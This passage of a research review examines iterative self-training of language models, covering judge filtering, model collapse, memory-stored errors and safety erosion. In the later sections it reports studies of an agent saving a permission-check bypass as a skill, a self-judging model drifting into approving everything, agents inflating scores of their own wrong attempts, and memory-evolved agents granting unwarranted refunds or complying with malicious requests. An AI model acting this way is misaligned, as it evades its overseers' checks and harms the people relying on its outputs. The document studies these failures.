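*RARE* (2026) deliberately set its filters to err towards rejecting good items rather than keeping bad ones, and eight researchers checked a sample of the filters' decisions.

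| Filter | Bad items among 120 kept | Good items among 120 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 8 | 51 |
| Questions | 12 | 59 |

The paper gives the rate of missed errors as 4.2%, but this divides the 20 bad items that the filters kept by all 480 items in the sample. Among the 240 items kept, the rate is 8.3%. Nearly half of the rejected items were good, which is acceptable if new examples are easy to generate.

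Another option is to keep only the answers that several judges accept. If their errors are independent, three judges with β = 0.40 and α = 0.10 would all accept a wrong answer 6.4% of the time and a correct one 73% of the time. With q = 0.30, errors among the kept examples would fall from 16% with one judge to 3.6% with three. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, four judges with independent blind spots lowered the final error rate from 25% to 14%.

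Real judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

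Unanimity was more useful than the majority vote. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right about 90.9% of them. Keeping only these items would cut the error rate from 28% to 9%, but would discard two-thirds of the data. The 90.9% accuracy is well below the 99.99% that independent judges would have reached. Some of the judges' disagreement with people may reflect ambiguous sentences, since Kohli included many items that people had disagreed about.

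*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from filtering generated examples with three judges that must agree instead of one judge. The stricter filter reduced the number of examples from 16,147 to 6,438 and raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.1%. The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining examples, so the gain could partly reflect an easier set.

Finally, the judge can abstain when it is unsure. For a data filter, abstaining has the same immediate effect as rejecting, because the example doesn't enter the training set. The advantage is that a developer can send the uncertain cases to people and choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, do this for factual questions:

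1. The judge assesses a set of answers whose correctness the researchers already know, and each verdict gets an uncertainty score.
2. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong verdicts among those with lower uncertainty and calculate an upper confidence limit for the true error rate.
3. They choose the threshold that keeps the most verdicts while this limit stays below a target.
4. On new answers, a judge that is too uncertain searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains.

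With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a target of at most 20% wrong verdicts, about 45% of the answers to trivia questions needed no search. Stricter targets need more labelled examples. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of verdicts are wrong would take at least 59 labelled verdicts, all correct. The basic guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, so the researchers report a more cautious version that accounts for trying many thresholds.

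This guarantee limits the share of all verdicts that are wrong, whether they accept or reject an answer, but the share of wrong answers in the training data can be much higher. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge gives a verdict on all of them. If it accepts every correct answer and 100 of the wrong ones, only 10% of its verdicts are mistaken, but half of the answers it accepts are wrong. To limit errors in the training data, a developer should calculate the limit from the accepted answers alone. She also needs new labels after each round, because training changes the model's answers and the guarantee depends on new answers resembling the labelled ones.

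## What happens when the cycle is repeated

Each time the loop repeats, the generator changes, because the newly trained model writes the next answers. The developer can also change the judge, the prompts and the pool of training data. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), all of these change at once because an averaged copy of the improving model writes new problems for each round, checks its own data and guides the training. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a training method for agents such as robots, retrains a separate reward model in each round and uses a different batch of tasks each time, which saves computation and limits forgetting. Simpler loops keep the prompts and the judge fixed.

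### Starting from the original model or the latest one

In each round, the developer can train the latest model further or return to the original weights and train on the saved data. A model trained further keeps the effects of every earlier update, including the bad ones. If the developer restarts, earlier rounds can affect the new model only through the saved data, but training takes longer as that data accumulates.

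Like STaR, *MM-DataLoop* (2026) restarts in every round, so it can compare different data recipes over 34 rounds without one round's weights influencing the next. *EVO-WAM* (2026), which trains models that generate video and actions together, continues from the latest weights and mixes the original data with all the data it has kept since. *ABot-ER* (2026) continues after small changes to the data mixture but restarts after a change such as a new coordinate format, because what the model learned from the old format would interfere.

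Few studies directly compare restarting from the base model each round with continuing from a fine-tuned checkpoint. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025), a model that started from a fine-tuned checkpoint reached 96% of the performance of one that started from the base model. This result favours restarting, but the experiment did not follow both schedules over many rounds.

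Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, examined restarting with a growing pool. The task was to predict what a short Lua program prints. In each round, the current version of Qwen3-4B wrote new programs and predicted each one's output four times. Programs that it got wrong at least once went into the pool, along with the true output from a Lua interpreter. Schröder then trained the original model on the whole pool, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.

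On 2,340 new test programs, accuracy rose over three rounds from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7%. When Schröder trained the original model just once, on 2,100 programs that it had written and failed itself, it scored 14.6%. The three rounds therefore added at most 2.1 points over the same amount of data collected in one go, and this difference was inconclusive. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which each round depends on earlier results and amplifies them. By that definition, most of Schröder's gain came from having more data rather than from self-improvement.

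To separate the two causes, *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) kept one solution per question and replaced the whole dataset in every round, so the pool never grew. Accuracy still improved, so repeated rounds can help without a larger pool.

Schröder's results also show how easily a developer can misread progress between rounds. The first round seemed to help a great deal on an earlier test, which contained only programs that the original model had failed, but it added almost nothing on the new test. The third-round models lost between 14% and 30% of the answers that their predecessors had got right on the earlier test, although they had trained on all the same data and more. Much of this was probably chance, since retraining on identical data with a different random seed also changed dozens of answers from right to wrong and dozens from wrong to right.

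### How an error grows or dies out

Suppose the judge stays the same and each round uses a new dataset. Let qₖ be the probability that the model answers a particular prompt wrongly in round k. If β and α are measured on answers to this prompt, filtering multiplies the odds of an error (the ratio of wrong to correct answers) by β/(1 − α), as in the previous section.

Now suppose that the trained model imitates the kept answers exactly. Its error rate in the next round is then the share of errors among those answers:

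qₖ₊₁ / (1 − qₖ₊₁) = qₖ / (1 − qₖ) × β / (1 − α)

After n rounds with the same judge,

odds of an error = starting odds × (β / (1 − α))ⁿ

With β = 0.40 and α = 0.10, each round multiplies the odds of an error by 0.44. An error rate of 30% falls to 16%, then 7.8%, then 3.6%. Repetition makes a mediocre judge quite effective because each round filters data that the previous rounds have already cleaned.

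The same arithmetic makes errors more common when the judge accepts them more often than correct answers, for example because it shares a common misconception. With β = 0.90 and α = 0.40, each round multiplies the odds of an error by 1.5, so an error rate of 2% grows to 13% in five rounds and 54% in ten. If the judge always accepts an error and never rejects a correct answer, the odds don't change, which matches the error floor that Rajput and colleagues proposed.

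A developer who watches only the average could miss this. Suppose 90% of her prompts are like the first example and 10% are like the second (toy numbers):

| After round | Error rate, ordinary prompts | Error rate, prompts where the judge prefers the error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 54.1% | 5.4% |

Average accuracy improves in each of the first five rounds while the favoured errors spread. After ten rounds, it is still far higher than at the start, but nearly all of the remaining errors are ones the loop made common.

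The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The judge's two rates stay the same. In practice, β may rise as the model improves.
- The model learns exactly the mixture of answers in the data. Real training is approximate.
- Training on one prompt does not affect another. In reality, learning a correct method could also remove a favoured error elsewhere, or a misconception could spread to related prompts.
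- The judge treats all wrong answers to the prompt alike. If it catches some and misses others, the ones it misses will gradually make up more of what remains.
- There are enough samples for chance to play no part.

### Model collapse and the value of real data

If β equals 1 − α, the filter has no effect and the calculation predicts no change. With a limited number of samples, however, the model still changes by chance. Suppose it gives a probability of 1% to an unusual but correct answer, and the next model trains on 100 samples. The answer has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If so, a model that exactly matched the distribution of its training samples would never produce that answer again.

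Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this kind of decline model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In the early stage, a model loses rare content. By the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. If each model imitated its training data exactly and no new data were added, all but one answer would eventually disappear, and each answer's chance of surviving would equal its original probability. Real models also add errors because they cannot represent or learn the data perfectly.

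The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on text produced by the one before. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also a growing number of strange passages that the first model would probably never have produced. Without any original data, the models' perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, it worsened only slightly. The researchers generated text by searching for likely continuations rather than sampling from the model's full range, which may have added to the narrowing.

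Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually keep their old data. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on simple stories. Predictions got worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed as good or improved when they added the output to the original stories and all earlier output. When the pool grew at the same rate but held only synthetic data, predictions still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered as well as having more data.

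They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In the table, 1 is the error of the first model, which was trained on real data.

| Data in round i | Error added in round i | Total after 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new synthetic batch | 1 | 10 | Grows without limit |
| i new synthetic batches | 1/i | 2.9 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
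| Real data and all earlier batches | 1/i² | 1.5 | Stays below 1.65 |

In the last row, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its random noise moves the fitted line only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² to the squared error.

In the same study, an image model's error rose slowly even when data accumulated. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a large accumulated pool of synthetic data made the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. An alternative is to keep the real data and add only the newest model's output, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

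These results concern random errors, which partly cancel out in a large pool. Real data is less effective against an error that the judge favours. Suppose that a share m of the training answers to a prompt comes from a source that is always right, and the rest comes from the loop. While an error is rare, each round multiplies its rate by about

(1 − m) × β / (1 − α)

If the filter keeps 90% of the model's wrong answers to a prompt (β = 0.90) and rejects 40% of its correct ones (α = 0.40), the error shrinks over repeated cycles only if real answers make up more than one-third of the training data for that prompt (m > 1/3). If they make up 10%, the error grows until the model answers the prompt wrongly 70% of the time. Real answers to other prompts would help only if the model generalised from them.

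The developer can also correct the synthetic data before training on it. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model that generates human movement on the real data and its own corrected output. After 50 rounds, the movements broke the laws of physics without correction but remained realistic with it, even when there was as much synthetic data as real data. This resembles training on revisions, except that the corrections came from a physics simulator, which adds outside knowledge that a model doesn't bring in when it revises its own answers.

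### Repeated pre-training on larger models

The early experiments mostly used very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones, OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the latest model wrote a billion tokens of text and then trained on them. It wrote the text either with no prompt or by continuing from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

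The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell in every round for both the 7B and 13B models, with all three ways of starting the text. The 7B model's average fell from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0%, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. These losses are much smaller than those in the late stage of collapse.

The researchers also tried filtering the text by its perplexity under the current model. Over one round, the 7B model's score fell from 59.9% to 59.5% without the filter, and ended at 59.9% when they kept only moderately predictable text. A filter like this may have β close to 1 − α, since a false statement can be as predictable as a true one.

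The quality of the generated text was a more likely cause of the decline than its variety or the training settings. GPT-4o preferred a curated real corpus to the 7B model's free-form text in 86% of comparisons after the first round and 98% after the third. Training on a billion tokens from that corpus raised the 7B model's average to 60.6% and left the 13B model's at 65.3%, so the training settings were not the main cause. Low variety did not seem to be the cause either, because the researchers found no consistent relationship between the variety of the generated text and the test scores.

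Nakamura and colleagues conclude that simple self-training inherently leads to decline, and that successful methods depend on outside intelligence that people build into the prompts and filters. Their experiments support the first claim for this kind of unguided text. They did not test a loop with careful prompts and a strong filter, so the second claim is an inference.

### Repeated rounds with an exact checker

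Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, added an exact checker to the linear-regression setting. Their model predicts a number and adds random noise of typical size τ to create a training answer. The checker keeps the answer if it is within δ of the true value, and the next model learns from the answers that pass.

Suppose the true value is 10 and the model predicts 9. If τ = 3 and δ = 0.5, some noisy answers land between 9.5 and 10.5, and the checker keeps only those. Their average is close to 10, so the next model learns a better prediction. If τ = 0.1, almost no answer reaches 9.5. The checker then mostly keeps answers to questions the model already predicts well, and training on them teaches it little.

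Sheen and Zhou prove that repeated rounds work well when the filter is tight compared with the noise, enough answers pass and the starting error is not too large. Each round then multiplies the squared error inherited from the original model by at most

(2/9) × (δ/τ)⁴

If these conditions hold with δ at half τ, at most about 1.4% of the inherited error remains after one round. Each round also adds some sampling error, which stays bounded over repeated rounds. Progress can be very slow with a loose filter. If δ is ten times τ, reducing the inherited error by a fixed proportion takes on the order of 100 rounds.

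The researchers compare the noise to sampling temperature, which controls how much a language model varies its answers. By this analogy, a developer who sets the temperature too low gives the checker little to select from. A stricter filter passes fewer answers, so it is not always better. In an experiment on predicting how similar people would find two sentences, a moderately strict filter gave the best results. This may be partly because the human ratings used as the true values were inconsistent.

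The theorem for repeated rounds covers only training that updates every coefficient, so it does not directly apply to methods such as LoRA. It also requires a checker with access to the true value. If a judge marked 12 as the correct answer to the example, the same selection would train the model towards 12, as the odds calculation predicts for a favoured error.

### Losing variety with correct data

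Repeated training can make a model worse at solving unusual problems, even when every training example is correct. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained Qwen3-4B to infer a small text-editing program from two examples of its input and output. An interpreter tested each proposed program on further examples, and only programs that passed went into the training data. Each round of training used only the data from that round.

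The table gives the percentage of tasks that the model solved at least once.

| | Easier tasks, 8 attempts | Easier tasks, 64 attempts | Harder tasks, 8 attempts | Harder tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model did better than the starting model with 8 attempts and worse with 64. The starting model also did better with 64 attempts in each of Strozzi's four training runs.

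A toy example shows how both can happen. Suppose the starting model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems in a single attempt. Its chance of solving each one is then 34% within 8 attempts and 96% within 64. After training, its single-attempt chance is 50% on the first problem and 0.1% on the second. Averaged over the two problems, its chance of success within 8 attempts has risen from 34% to 50%, but its chance within 64 has fallen from 96% to 53%. The second problem will also rarely contribute an example to the next round.

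If the model imitated the accepted answers exactly, its chance of solving any problem with an accepted answer could only rise, because a perfect checker removes only wrong answers. This loss must therefore come from how training on one problem affects the model's answers to others, or from correct solutions that the samples missed. The training data became more varied, rising from 2.8 to 4.1 different correct programs per solved task, so a developer who measures variety only in the training data could miss a loss of variety in the model.

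Progress also slowed in the second round. Averaged over the four runs, the first round added 7.2 points on the easier tasks with 8 attempts, and the second added 1.9. On the harder tasks, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. Strozzi concludes that the loop makes existing abilities easier to use but does not create new ones. Two rounds with one small model are not enough to show this is always true. Strozzi also cites work on prolonged reinforcement learning that found the opposite: the trained model solved more problems at every number of attempts, including some the original model never solved. That work used a wide range of tasks and thousands of training steps.

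### Training the judge along with the generator

The main argument for training both the judge and the generator is that a fixed judge can fall behind as the generator improves and its mistakes become subtler. According to *On-Policy Self-Training*, a better model could help the next round by giving more accurate guidance, writing better problems and letting fewer wrong answers through. Its method averages the guiding copy's weights over many training steps, so that brief fluctuations have little effect. *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* reports that Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models improved at both following instructions and judging answers when they trained on both. The refreshed copy used by Yin and colleagues also worked, although it guided training and did not select data.

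Repeating the cycle may make the judge more lenient instead of more accurate. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this with Command R7B, a Cohere model. They broke each prompt into a checklist, with items such as "uses exactly three bullet points", and rewarded each answer according to how many items a judge said it met. In one version, the model judged its own answers, and reinforcement learning trained it to answer and judge at the same time.

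With a separate, fixed judge, the generator can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge scores higher. When the generator and judge share weights, training can also raise the reward by making the judge approve more answers. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". The reward rises but no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, so the judge no longer filters anything. In the earlier calculation, β approaches 1 and α approaches 0.

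The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions that rule-based programs can mark.

| Judge during training | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
| Starting model, fixed | 200 | 73.8 |
| Same model, updated without safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Same model, updated with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 500 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, fixed | 500 | 85.0 |
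| Rule-based checker | 500 | 88.9 |

Without safeguards, the score dropped by almost 19 points. Using the starting model as a fixed judge prevented this drop but did not improve the score. The drop therefore seems to come from updating the judge, not just from letting a model assess answers like its own.

The remedy had four parts:

- The model also trained as a judge on examples with known labels.
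- It trained on judgements of its own recent answers, but only where repeated votes mostly agreed.
- A penalty discouraged it from saying yes to items in answers that had failed at least part of the checklist.
- Several votes on each item, instead of one, made the reward less noisy.

With labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the score was 74.8%. A weaker penalty raised it to 75.6%, using recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. Too strong a penalty can make the judge reject good answers as well as bad ones.

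The safeguards turned a large loss into a small gain, but Dash and colleagues trained these versions for only 100 steps, while the 55.1% comes from step 400. It is therefore unclear whether the safeguards prevent the collapse or only delay it. The researchers also reported the best run from several learning rates, which may account for part of the three-point gain. A separate, stronger judge was much more effective.

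The labelled examples are important because they come from outside the loop. Votes on recent answers can make a judge more consistent, but if the judge shares the generator's misconception, repeated votes will only reinforce the error. A similar problem may explain why Reflect worked less well when Bell and colleagues used their fine-tuned models in every role. Before each new round, a developer can test the updated judge on a fixed set of wrong answers and some newly labelled ones. If the judge accepts more of the fixed set than before, it has become more lenient. If its acceptance rate rises only on the new answers, the generator's mistakes have probably become harder to catch.

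## Why a persistent error is harder to correct than a one-off error

Once a developer stores an error or trains a model on it, correcting the answer where it first appeared no longer removes it. The extra work needed to remove it depends on where it ended up.

Suppose an American user asks how many litres a 10-gallon tank holds. In its reflection, the model writes the rule "one gallon is 4.546 litres", which is correct for the British gallon, but a US gallon is 3.785 litres. The revision therefore gives 45.5 litres instead of 37.9.

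### One mistake in three places

In a single conversation, the rule exists only in the context, so it affects the revision and any later answer that converts gallons, but not the next conversation. A user who can see the reflection can point out the mistaken sentence, and a reply such as "I meant US gallons" will usually fix the answer.

Now suppose the model works as an agent and saves the rule as a lesson. It loads the lesson whenever a task seems to call for it, so the error affects its answers to other people's questions about gallons. Those people usually can't see the memory file, but the developer can read the rule and delete it. By then, the agent may have stored results based on the rule, such as a note that a car that travels 25 miles per gallon uses 11.3 litres per 100 kilometres, when the true figure is 9.4. The developer would not find this entry by searching for "4.546".

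Finally, suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on the revision. She drops the reflection, so the training data contains the answer of 45.5 litres but not the rule that produced it. The model now tends to give that answer to everyone who asks the question. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a fact doesn't always teach what follows from it, so the model may or may not use the same wrong factor for a 12-gallon tank. The developer can't find the rule by reading the weights, so she has to ask the model questions and study its answers.

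| | Conversation | Memory file | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outputs affected | The rest of that conversation | Tasks that load the rule or a record based on it | Possibly any answer from the model, and any model trained on its outputs |
| Who can see the error | The user, if the reflection is visible | Anyone with access to the file | Nobody directly, only through outputs |
| Tracing the source | Read the conversation | Possible if entries keep their origin and earlier versions | Needs the saved training data, and often experiments |
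| Removing it | Correct it or start again | Delete the rule and whatever came from it | Restore an earlier model or change the weights again |

The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from programming. One coding agent bypasses a permission check once and keeps no record of it. Another saves the workaround as a skill, gets a high score for it and reuses it. A model trained on that agent's work may learn the same workaround.

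Evidence about memory doesn't automatically apply to weights. If an agent's weights never changed, the developer can restore its original behaviour by emptying its memory, but this doesn't undo changes that training has made to a model's weights.

### One record, many answers

The number of answers an error affects matters for correction. As a toy example, suppose 1,000 later questions involve US gallons, and the agent would normally get 10 of them wrong. It loads an incorrect stored rule for 800 of the questions and follows it in 720. A user who corrects their own answer fixes one of more than 720 errors. Deleting the rule fixes nearly all of them, but only if someone realises that they share a cause.

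Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, tested how well correction at the source works in an assistant that keeps records of what users tell it and show it over several sessions. In one example, a record labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asks for the frangipani photos, the assistant retrieves the record, cites it as evidence and returns the wallflower photo.

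The researchers planted errors like this in the memory behind questions that the assistant had answered correctly. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. With the planted errors in memory, the assistant gave 267 wrong answers. When the researchers restored only the altered fact, 209 of these answers became right again. Another 55 were due to chance or also occurred with the control, and only 3 stayed wrong.

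An error in memory can be very easy to repair if someone knows which record to fix. Jiang and colleagues knew because they had planted the error. Their records were facts from conversations, whereas a general lesson drawn from a reflection may affect a wider range of tasks.

### The error gets into later data

An error can persist even after its source is gone. For example, an agent that reads the entry about 11.3 litres after the developer has deleted the original rule could infer from it that a gallon is 4.546 litres.

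When a wrong rule influences what an agent does, the agent stores a record of its actions and later infers the same rule from that record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Deleting the rule leaves the record in place, so the agent can infer the rule again. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simpler process in a driving agent. The agent retrieves a flawed record as an example, drives a little worse because of it, and stores the result for future use.

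Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep records of their attempts but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent can write fresh guidance from old records, and it discards the guidance afterwards. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved by this agent, by one that stores its guidance, and by a standard agent with no memory between tasks.

| Model and task | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
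|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, simulated household tasks | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, simulated household tasks | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four cases. For Llama, storing it was hardly better than no memory, but for Qwen stored guidance was still very useful. The table doesn't show that wrong lessons caused the gap, because guidance written for the current task may fit it better than old guidance. The evidence for error reproduction itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that earlier lessons were associated with later ones, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

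These results concern memory, but an unwanted habit can also return through training data. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it, and the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI then found many answers mentioning these creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model.

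A fondness for goblins is a stylistic habit that came from a reward, while a false rule comes from a reflection, but both can return through the same closed loop. OpenAI did not report how much of the increase came from training on the models' own outputs. Whether an error grows this way depends on how often the filter accepts it compared with correct answers, as in the earlier odds calculation.

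### The judge may learn the same error

If a judge can read the agent's memory, it may check an answer against the stored rule, and the answer of 45.5 litres then looks well supported. The wrong answers in the MemDoctor experiments also looked well supported, because the assistant could quote a faulty record as evidence. Jiang and colleagues warn that a diagnosis that relies on the quoted record will attribute the mistake to the final answer, when it was made much earlier.

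*Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study in which agents scored their own attempts without reference answers. The agents gave wrong attempts inflated scores and then reused them. The paper also cites work in which reflections repeated themselves and reinforced false beliefs.

If the error is in the weights, a model trained on 45.5 litres may also accept that answer when it acts as the judge, since Jin and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own mistakes. This is an inference, because their study did not train a false rule into a model and test the judge before and after. A judge with separate, frozen weights and no access to the memory would avoid both problems, unless it already had the same misconception.

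### Losing track of where the error came from

The gallon rule is true in Britain, but the lesson is wrong because it leaves out the country. A developer who reads only the lesson can't tell whether the original task was British or American. Gong and colleagues point out that summaries often lose such conditions, and that rewriting can hide which records a lesson came from. *KEEPER* (2026) describes claims that were already wrong in an agent's memory and survived repeated rewriting alongside valid facts.

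MemDoctor can trace an error because it logs every version of every record. It works backwards from the answer:

1. Do the records that the model saw contain the facts it needed?
2. If not, are those facts in a record that the search ranked too low?
3. If not, did an earlier version of a record contain them before an update removed them?
4. If not, the error goes back to when the model first wrote the record, and the model has to reread the original conversation to repair it.

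A developer can carry out the third step only if she has kept earlier versions of the memory, and she needs the conversation to make the repair in the fourth.

Good records don't guarantee a correct answer. The researchers examined 467 ordinary failures by replacing each stage's output with a correct one and checking whether this fixed the answer. They found the source of 394 of them. Of these, 62% began before the answering stage, usually because the search missed the right record.

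OpenAI took months to trace why its models kept mentioning goblins. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but the rise did not look alarming. After GPT-5.4, it noticed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs that did not, and found that the reward used to train the Nerdy personality favoured those that did in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

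By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it also added an instruction to suppress the habit. OpenAI had its own training data and reward signals to examine and an unusual word to search for, but a developer would find it much harder to trace the source of a wrong conversion factor.

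### Useful lessons with harmful effects

Some persistent errors are harder to correct than the gallon rule, which is a single false statement. They come from many records that are each harmless and often useful, so there is no obvious line to delete.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B that spent three rounds fixing bugs in real software projects and stored strategies from its attempts. On a sample of 50 bugs, its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its context. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

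Emptying the agent's memory would restore its refusals, because its weights had not changed, but would also erase what it had learned about fixing bugs. Shao and colleagues instead told the agent to treat the memories as references and make its own decision. The refusal rate rose only to 66.9%, while the success rate on the 50 bugs stayed at 60%.

In another experiment, a single event seems to have been enough. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with high ratings. This case is closer to the gallon rule because a developer could find the record and remove it. The timing is approximate because the researchers tested the agent with only ten questions every ten rounds.

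In a related test with hand-written records, a customer asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a full refund. Its stated reason was that refunds had a historical success rate of 99.5%. An error caused by a wrong lesson in memory can therefore be very easy to trace.

### Harmless experience and unsafe behaviour

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether experience from harmless tasks is enough to make an agent less safe. They let seven models collect experience on websites and in simulated homes, without changing the models' weights. Unsafe behaviour increased in all seven.

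The researchers also checked whether a longer prompt could explain this by replacing the retrieved experience with extra instructions of about the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out, for the five models in this test.

| Model | Before | With experience | With other text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
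| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The effect came from the content of the experience, not its length. Much of the experience described how to complete a task step by step, and the researchers think this encouraged the agents to act when they should have refused. Retrieving more entries made the effect stronger.

Part of the increase has a less worrying explanation. Annotators examined cases in which the experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and they attributed some of them mainly to better formatting. In those cases, the agent had been safe partly because it couldn't produce a usable plan, and the examples showed it how to write one. On household tasks, this was the main cause in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model.

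No model returned to its original level of safety as it collected more experience. In a longer run of over 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to over 55%. But nothing in the procedure encouraged a recovery, since the agents kept adding the same kind of experience. Removing the experience is a better test of correction, and the last column of the table shows that this brought the rates close to where they started, so the change lasted only as long as the agents used the memory.

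Zhao and colleagues also tried adding records in which the agent refused harmful tasks. This limited the unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A developer can use examples of one habit to counter another, but may overcorrect.

### The same problem in the weights

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had changed their own weights. In the main method, called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks, solves them and learns from the results of running the code. These models learned from tasks they made themselves, not from reflections. They got better at mathematics and programming but became less safe on every safety test. Their safety declined gradually during training, unlike the sudden change in the customer-service agent.

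The training data contained programming tasks and nothing harmful, so a filter for dangerous content would have had nothing to remove. The researchers also fine-tuned the starting model on the correct solutions alone, which is close to the loop described in this report. That model handled 52.25% of harmful requests safely, compared with 63.5% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that training on a narrow goal erodes safety even when the data is harmless.

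If that is right, training on reflections and revisions could have the same effect, because the explanation doesn't depend on who made up the tasks. The effect could be weaker if the revisions cover many subjects or include refusals, since they would put less pressure on the model to always complete the task. The experiments with memory can't settle this, because reading a list of strategies is a different process from updating billions of weights.

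### Errors that recur without storage

Every answer comes from the weights, so it may seem wrong to contrast errors in the weights with one-off errors. For example, a model that treats every gallon as a British gallon may repeat the mistake in every conversation, even if nobody has ever saved one of its answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, show that persistent errors are common. They asked models factual questions and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

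"One-off" therefore describes what happened to an output, not how likely the model is to repeat it. The effect of training on an error is the increase in its probability. If the model gave the wrong number of litres 1% of the time before training and 60% afterwards (toy numbers), the loop created nearly all of the problem. If it already gave that answer 95% of the time, the loop changed little for this model, although the saved answer can still teach the error to another model.

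The objection also shows that errors in memory aren't always harder to correct. A developer can delete a stored rule in seconds. If the same misconception comes from the original training, there is no stored rule to delete, and a correction made in conversation lasts only until that conversation ends.

### Can later learning replace the error?

With a good filter, the training loop can often correct the model's errors. But the errors that persist tend to be the ones the filter accepts, so the developer has to introduce something new to remove them.

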